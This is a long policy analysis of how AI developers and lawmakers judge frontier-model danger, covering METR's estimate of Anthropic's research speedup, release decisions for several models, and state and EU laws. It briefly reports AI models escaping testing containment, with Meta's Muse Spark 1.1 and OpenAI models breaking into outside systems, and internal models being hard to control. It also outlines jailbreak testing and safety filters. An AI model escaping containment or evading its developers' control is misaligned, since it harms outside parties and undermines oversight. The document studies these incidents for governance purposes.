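Judging by the damage reported by then, the use of AI turned out well here. Researchers used it to find two dangerous flaws, and website owners could fix them before criminals attacked on a large scale. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would invest in the best tools and use them. But the early leak could have made the outcome much worse, and a count of damage doesn't include that risk. The episode is more useful as evidence about the earlier steps between ability and harm. It shows that people can use current models to find critical flaws in very widely used software, and that many owners of major websites didn't trust the fixes to arrive in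 time.

### Ten years without a catastrophe

The absence of a disaster is evidence that disasters are unlikely, but it is weak evidence when the disaster would be rare anyway. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 5% a year. The chance of going ten years without one is still about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without an incident rule out only a yearly probability above about 26%. Ruling out 5% would take 59 years without an incident. Someone who initially considered yearly probabilities of 5% and 0.5% equally likely should still, after ten years without an incident, think there is about a 39% chance that 5% is the correct figure.

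Respondents put the yearly risk of an outbreak even lower, at 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if models gave novices a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. The probability of a decade without an outbreak is about 97% in the first case and 93% in the second, so such a decade would barely help anyone tell the two cases apart. All these calculations also assume that the risk stays the same. But models keep improving, so a lack of incidents in 2024 is weak evidence about what people could do with the models of late 2026.

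Even for common harms such as phishing, the damage data are too poor to reveal a modest increase due to AI. Developers can learn more from what happens before the harm, such as how many people seek help with an attack and how far they get. Those observations could replace some of the guesses in a risk model, but they can't show how often the last steps of an attack would succeed if nobody has yet reached them.

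### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

A company can observe its own research much more closely than it can observe criminals, so a rule based on observed outcomes should be easier to apply to research than to crime. Anthropic has such a rule for automated research, with the threshold set at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but it still had great difficulty deciding whether it had met the threshold.

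In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its findings on this danger. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered nearly uninformative because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

The public version of Anthropic's next report, in August, acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already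 crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

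METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
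| Benchmark index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The other methods fit the data about equally well in most cases, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the benchmarks can establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation no longer works once unreleased internal models are included.

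METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. If so, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this figure little weight, and faster researchers don't speed up the company's progress to the same degree.

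Even a firm estimate that the pace had doubled would not have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the company uses a different comparison. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), its policy considers both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. METR's earlier period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 25% above that period's average, METR's doubling would be only 1.6 times that pace and fall short of the threshold.

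### Met on expectation

On 10 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public, announced that the company had met the threshold. In a passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic bases this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, for the policy to apply, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling.

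Measurement had already corrected some poor forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Under a rule based only on such forecasts, the threshold would have seemed far off. Measurement also prevented an overestimate, because it kept the staff's twelvefold speedup from being mistaken for that of the whole company.

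But observed progress always lags somewhat behind the current pace. Suppose that research runs at its old pace for six months and then at three times that pace for the next six. The average pace for the year is double the old one, so a rule that applies when the yearly average doubles would take effect only after research had run at triple speed for half a year. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. The delay matters more if the pace is still rising, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

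A company that judges by what it expects can act sooner, but outsiders then need to see its forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because it said the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust much of the reasoning.

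The filing is even harder to check because, as Zinner notes, it names no future models and gives neither the size nor the timing of the expected acceleration. The company decided that it had met its threshold, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such a risk early. Another company could announce with as little detail that it expects no doubling, and outsiders would be no better able to challenge it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report and Anthropic's other evidence, which would let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator examine the forecasts without revealing them to competitors.

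## Release decisions and the grounds given for them

A company has to decide whether to release a model before most of the evidence about its use exists. Between May 2025 and November 2026, several developers explained their release decisions in enough detail for outsiders to compare the stated reasons with the companies' written rules.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a verdict

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public with its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that a model in the near future might. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

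The policy in force covered this situation because, as Anthropic explained at the time, it required stricter safeguards for a model that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below a capability threshold. An outsider who knew the test results could have predicted the decision. The decision was based on the capability threshold, although this threshold was really a test of uplift.

Caution also had fairly minor drawbacks. The new filters targeted long chains of weapons instructions rather than single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic's tests suggested that they would require only a moderate amount of extra computing. To protect the weights, the company used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them through a slow connection.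 If further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could remove or adjust the safeguards.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This made the standard easier to meet just before the company first had to meet it, though the revision may have been minor, as Anthropic said.

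### gpt-oss: two comparisons before publishing weights

A developer can't adjust a model's safeguards after publishing its weights. Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, it retrained the larger one, as a malicious user might, to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even after this retraining, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

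The comparison with o3 is a capability test, and the comparison with other open models is a test of marginal risk. Both supported release, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the results had conflicted. The capability result is the better ground for an irreversible decision, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous other companies' models already are. It can still go out of date if someone finds a better way to retrain the model.

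### Claude Mythos Preview: withheld without a rule

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. Anthropic gave the model's cyber abilities as the main reason. In testing, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, but attackers could use it too if the model were widely available.

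In a footnote, Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. Version 3 of the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Under the policy, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone had access to the model. Someone predicting the decision from the policy and the test results would have expected a public release.

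The policy's definition of catastrophe helps explain the gap. It covers threats to human existence or to the basic stability of global systems, whereas the definition Anthropic uses for legal compliance sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. A wave of cyberattacks could therefore cost many billions of dollars without meeting the policy's definition.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, found it alarming that the policy had not identified the danger. He had already worried that it lacked a major cyber category, and he found the omission especially strange because Anthropic knew about Mythos when it issued version 3. The dates partly support him, since Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, the same month the company rewrote the policy. But Anthropic says only that early signs in training pointed to strong *general*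 capabilities, so it may not yet have known how good the model was at hacking.

A more charitable view is that Anthropic reserves the policy for the largest dangers and uses ordinary judgment for the rest. On that view, nothing went wrong in April, but the policy is a poor guide to who will get access to the next model. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that everything depends on trust, because whether Anthropic does the sensible thing depends on its willingness to do so, not on its policy.

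Of the three tests, Anthropic relied most on capability, since it had watched the model find and exploit the flaws. Its reasoning also resembles an outcome criterion, because the company had a particular harm in mind and thought a public release would make it more likely. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of the harm supports the decision but can't have guided it, because it appeared three months later.

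### A biology threshold with a disputed meaning

The policy did have a relevant threshold for biology, but Anthropic chose not to apply it literally. A model would reach the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a capable group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert members, make and use a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold, because they make such teams more productive in general.

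Anthropic argued that the threshold was meant for a much larger change, comparable to giving attackers constant access to a world-leading expert, and Mythos Preview fell short of that standard. The company said it would probably rewrite the threshold, and did so the following month. By June, a model met the threshold only if it could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom attackers now lack.

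The new wording is better, because a threshold that many existing models already cross can't distinguish the dangerous models. But Anthropic settled on this interpretation in the same document that reported the model's results. A company that really had crossed its own threshold could have made the same argument, and outsiders would have struggled to tell the difference.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model in two forms

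On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with its cyber safeguards lifted, and Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the public with extra safeguards. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview.

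The model's safeguards, rather than its capability, can explain this change. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had strong enough protection against misuse. In its launch post, it judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It also described the danger as the uplift the model could give malicious actors compared with sources such as search engines. Anthropic added the safeguards because of this uplift, and based its decision to release on the risk that remained with them in place.

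Separate AI systems check each conversation with Fable 5. If they detect a request related to hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tuned these filters broadly enough that they also catch many harmless requests, but they affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5 also has filters for requests about building frontier AI models, because Anthropic worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. That worry doesn't fit neatly into any of the three tests, since the harm would come from a different model.

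The evidence that the cyber filters worked was good but incomplete. With the filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks, though nobody tried to evade the filters in that test. One outside partner tried 30 public methods of bypassing the safeguards, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. But AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks.

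With Anterola and colleagues' central figures, the filters would have to prevent about 98.5% of the added harm to keep it below $1 billion a year. Anthropic's tests can't establish that, because they measure how often requests succeed, and one effective jailbreak shared among criminals could quickly change that rate. Anthropic planned for this by monitoring use and keeping all traffic for 30 days, so it could find and stop jailbreaks before people used them widely.

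### Stricter biology filters below the threshold

Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached its rewritten threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against this conclusion came from an exercise in protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

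Six teams are too few to show that the generalists were better, since chance alone would put generalists in the top two places one time in five. But the result would be surprising if the specialists had kept a large advantage. The graders also estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team worked without the model, so this estimate was not tested.

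Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that experts considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Still, Anthropic thought that the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, and it added filters that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore based its safeguards on evidence of uplift below the threshold rather than on the threshold itself.

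The filters offer no protection if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thought that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of using the model's biology abilities without the filters, for instance by stealing the weights. It accepted this risk partly because it didn't believe such states were prioritizing an attempt. That judgment about attackers' priorities is part of estimating expected harm, and no test of the model could establish it.

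### The US government suspends access

Three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both forms of the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

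Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic replied with an argument about marginal risk. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

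This is persuasive evidence that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about Fable 5 as a whole, because another technique might unlock abilities that other models lack. The government may have been worried about this, but outsiders can't tell whether the government applied a test of capability, uplift or expected harm, because its letter didn't explain the decision.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, which makes sense if the main question was who would use the model rather than what it could do. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

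By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, even though the company considered the technique harmless. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's argument about marginal risk may have helped its case, but the company still added the safeguard.

Anthropic then proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks by four factors: how much more they let a user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the method. "Existing tools" includes weaker AI models, so a jailbreak would count as less severe once a competitor had released a model with the same ability.

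Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic released its next version in the same two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September.

### Muse Spark: Meta's method in practice

Meta's decision on its Muse Spark model was the first real test of its outcome-led framework. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The company could not rule out that a public deployment would materially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. After adding safeguards, it rated the risk moderate or lower and released the model in its assistant, Meta AI.

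The rating shows the possible effect of Meta's change of baseline. Meta tested Muse Spark on the steps that usually stop people from making or using such weapons and compared it with three open models.

| Area tested | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

In biology, Muse Spark offered nothing beyond what anyone could already get from a downloadable model. Meta could have argued under version 1.1 of its framework that the biological danger was therefore not "net new", but version 2 did not allow that argument.

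Meta based its release decision on its safeguards. The deployed system scored 98% on the BioTIER refusal test, above the framework's minimum of 80%. But in a test covering harmful content in general, an automated attacker that adapted its requests over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. This test doesn't directly measure the biology safeguards, but its result is a reason not to rely on a refusal rate alone.

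Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower, mainly because of weak results. The model solved 65.4% of the Cybench problems, compared with 93% for Opus 4.6, and completed none of the attacks in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. The testing company Irregular agreed, concluding in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model could help a skilled operator with narrow tasks but did not "materially alter the cyber threat landscape". Irregular drew this conclusion about real-world effects from tests of the model alone, which is reasonable only because the model did so poorly on complete attacks.

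Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards in the next version, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026). The model's Cybench score rose to 92.9%, but it still succeeded only 0.5% of the time on CyScenarioBench and 0.8% on ExploitGym, another hard test. Meta added safeguards and offered the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools.

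In that report, Meta described its high-risk threshold as "defined in terms of model capabilities". A few pages later, it asked whether *deployment* could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, which is closer to the framework's wording. A dangerous model with very limited access would meet the first description but not the second. In practice, Meta used capability tests to rate the unprotected model and a judgment of residual risk to decide on the release. The outcomes it chose determined what it tested, but it did not visibly use any estimate of how often those outcomes would happen.

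On 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during cyber tests and broken into a real outside target. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning its containment of the model and its rules for reducing safeguards during testing. The harm came from testing, not customer use, so a stricter release condition would not have prevented it. The incident also shows that a success rate below 1% on difficult tests offers little reassurance, since many real targets are easier. Meta's framework gives a major incident as an example of when the company would update its published assessment of a model.

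### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the skill before release

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training data. It released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

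The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model's score of 81% was still a gain of 48 points. Without the removal the gain would have been 57.5 points, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase.

This approach suits downloadable weights better than filters do, because users can switch filters off. But users can also retrain the model on the missing material, so the most useful number would be its score after someone has tried to restore the skill. OpenAI designed its tests of gpt-oss to answer that kind of question. Moonshot's ground for its change was capability, and the change probably made the model somewhat safer. The size of the reduction doesn't show whether 81% is low enough for an irreversible release.

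### November 2026: pausing releases and keeping models internal

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause reversed the judgment behind Fable 5 that filters were strong enough to make a very capable model safe for the public. The ground was again residual risk. A filter that lets through the same small share of harmful requests allows more harm as models become more capable, so filters have to improve just to keep the risk constant.

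Some employees doubted that better filters would make release safe. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

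Keeping a model internal protects against criminals who would use it through a public service, but much less against theft or a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Muse Spark incident supports this point, as does Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Anthropic feared the model could damage its internal systems, so it reviewed it for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic also told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its own releases.

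Internal use also has a drawback that an ordinary misuse test would not measure. The developer's researchers still benefit from the strongest model, while outside defenders and safety researchers lose access to it. If the model speeds up AI research, the company may reach the next dangerous level of capability sooner, with fewer outsiders able to anticipate it.

### Did the rules predict the decisions?

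The table compares each decision with what an outsider could have expected from the company's written rules. It leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Decision | What did most of the work | What the rules implied beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4: public, with stricter safeguards | Capability threshold worded as uplift | The same decision |
| gpt-oss: downloadable weights | Capability, supported by marginal risk | Release allowed below High |
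| Mythos Preview: vetted partners only | Capability, with a specific harm in mind | No restriction for cyber abilities |
| Fable 5: public, with filters | Uplift for the safeguards, residual risk for the release | A weighing of risks and benefits, with no fixed answer |
| Muse Spark: public, with safeguards | Capability for the rating, residual risk for the release | Release once Meta judged the risk moderate or lower |
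| Pause on new general releases | Residual risk | A pause allowed but not required |

One reading is that the rules worked. For Opus 4, gpt-oss and Muse Spark, the companies followed their frameworks. When Anthropic departed from its policy, with Mythos Preview and again in November, it was stricter than the policy required. A policy that sets a minimum can still be useful if the company sometimes does more. In April, Anthropic also announced its condition for a public release, before it knew how well the new filters would perform, and in June it said it had met that condition.

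The less favourable reading is that companies adjusted the rules to fit decisions they already wanted to make. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, and rewrote its biology threshold after admitting that a model had met the threshold as written. Meta published version 2 of its framework in the same month as its report on Muse Spark. The rules that did match the decisions also left the companies a lot of discretion. Meta's own officials decide when a high risk has become moderate, so almost any release can appear to comply.

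The timing alone doesn't prove this second reading. Companies learn most about a rule when they try to apply it, so honest corrections will also cluster around releases. A case in which a rule clearly forbade a profitable release, and the company obeyed, would be much better evidence than timing. None of these decisions is such a case. Opus 4 required filters, which cost much less than giving up the release, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although no rule required it. OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical came closer, since it caused real delays, but OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the rating. Company rules may also have stopped models before anyone outside heard of them, and those cases would be missing from the record.

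On balance, the companies' rules were a better guide to which dangers they would examine than to who would get access to the model. Access depended mostly on how far a company trusted its safeguards, and the written standards are vaguest on this point. Anthropic could use its pause to make its standard more precise. If it publishes the filter performance it requires before it has filters that achieve it, outsiders will be able to check the next release against a standard set in advance. They will again be unable to tell whether the standard preceded the release decision if Anthropic announces both on the same day.

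## Law, enforcement and the trade-offs between the criteria

Companies can change the release rules they set for themselves, as Anthropic and Meta have done. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have begun to turn such rules into legal duties. They mostly define the danger by the harm it could cause, but let each company set its own test for release.

### Two uses of harm in the law

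Lawmakers can use harm to define the risks that a developer has to manage. They can also make it the test for release, by banning any release that is too likely to cause the harm. California's legislature chose a ban in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

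The bill set an outcome criterion but didn't specify how large a risk was unreasonable. The developer would first have assessed whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing such a harm, keeping records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would then have added safeguards and judged the remaining risk. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so low standards across the industry might have helped a careless company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

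In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which uses harm only to define the risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and models that evade the control of their developer or user. It also covers models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

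Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", its safeguards, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. By the day of release, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

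California's SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing dangerous models. A developer could in principle conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish that conclusion and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed this. The law defines the danger in terms of harm and uses capability to detect it, but leaves the release decision to the developer.

They also set part of the baseline. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the public can get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model's weapons advice by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. SB 1047 was more lenient because it disregarded only the large models it covered, so a smaller model's answers could have counted as an existing source.

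New York made a similar change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) records that the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

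The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not ban release, and it copies two parts of California's SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk and the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. It is stricter in some details. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million instead of $1 million. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

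The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, and allows them to add risk estimates. They must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, include a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The company still decides what is acceptable, but must justify that decision to a regulator.

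### What California's definition missed

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's own models had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The law had not covered the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called this gap a mistake.

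The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe, which means more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside all of these, although it may be the best warning a regulator gets. *The Frontier Act*, a federal law proposed by the Office of Rep. Trahan, would count any loss of control and any unauthorized access to weights.

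SB 53's cyber definition leaves out other attacks too. In the state-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A billion-dollar attack run that way might not qualify, because people supervised the model. The single-incident rule also excludes large numbers of smaller crimes, which make up most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate for a public release. For attacks on critical infrastructure, SB 1047 would have covered both a series of attacks and a model that gave people precise instructions.

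### Enforcing a company's own promises

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalty. For serious violations, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost over $100 million to train, the limit for a first violation would have been more than $10 million. SB 1047 would also have let courts order a company to stop.

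Some breaches are easy to detect. In September 2026, the watchdog Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can investigate this allegation by checking whether the promised documents have appeared. It is much harder to show that a company misjudged a risk. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

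The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A commitment to pause when a model reaches a stated score is much easier to break than a commitment to *consider* pausing. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve published frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. It scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

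A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so many of the missing commitments were feasible. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve scored nothing for internal audit, which requires no new science. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, and several frameworks have changed since. But written commitments matter more under SB 53, because they are what the state can enforce.

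SB 53 makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework quietly, because it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That deadline may be too late to affect a release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had applied and the change had counted as material, the justification could have appeared as late as 22 days after the launch.

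In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough". It favours a duty on developers not to release unreasonably risky models.

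Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Models have quickly outgrown tests, which supports this view. But a transparency law protects the public from a dangerous release only if the company, or someone with power over it, acts on the disclosures.

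### What auditors could add

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits, and companies only have to describe how they use outside assessors.

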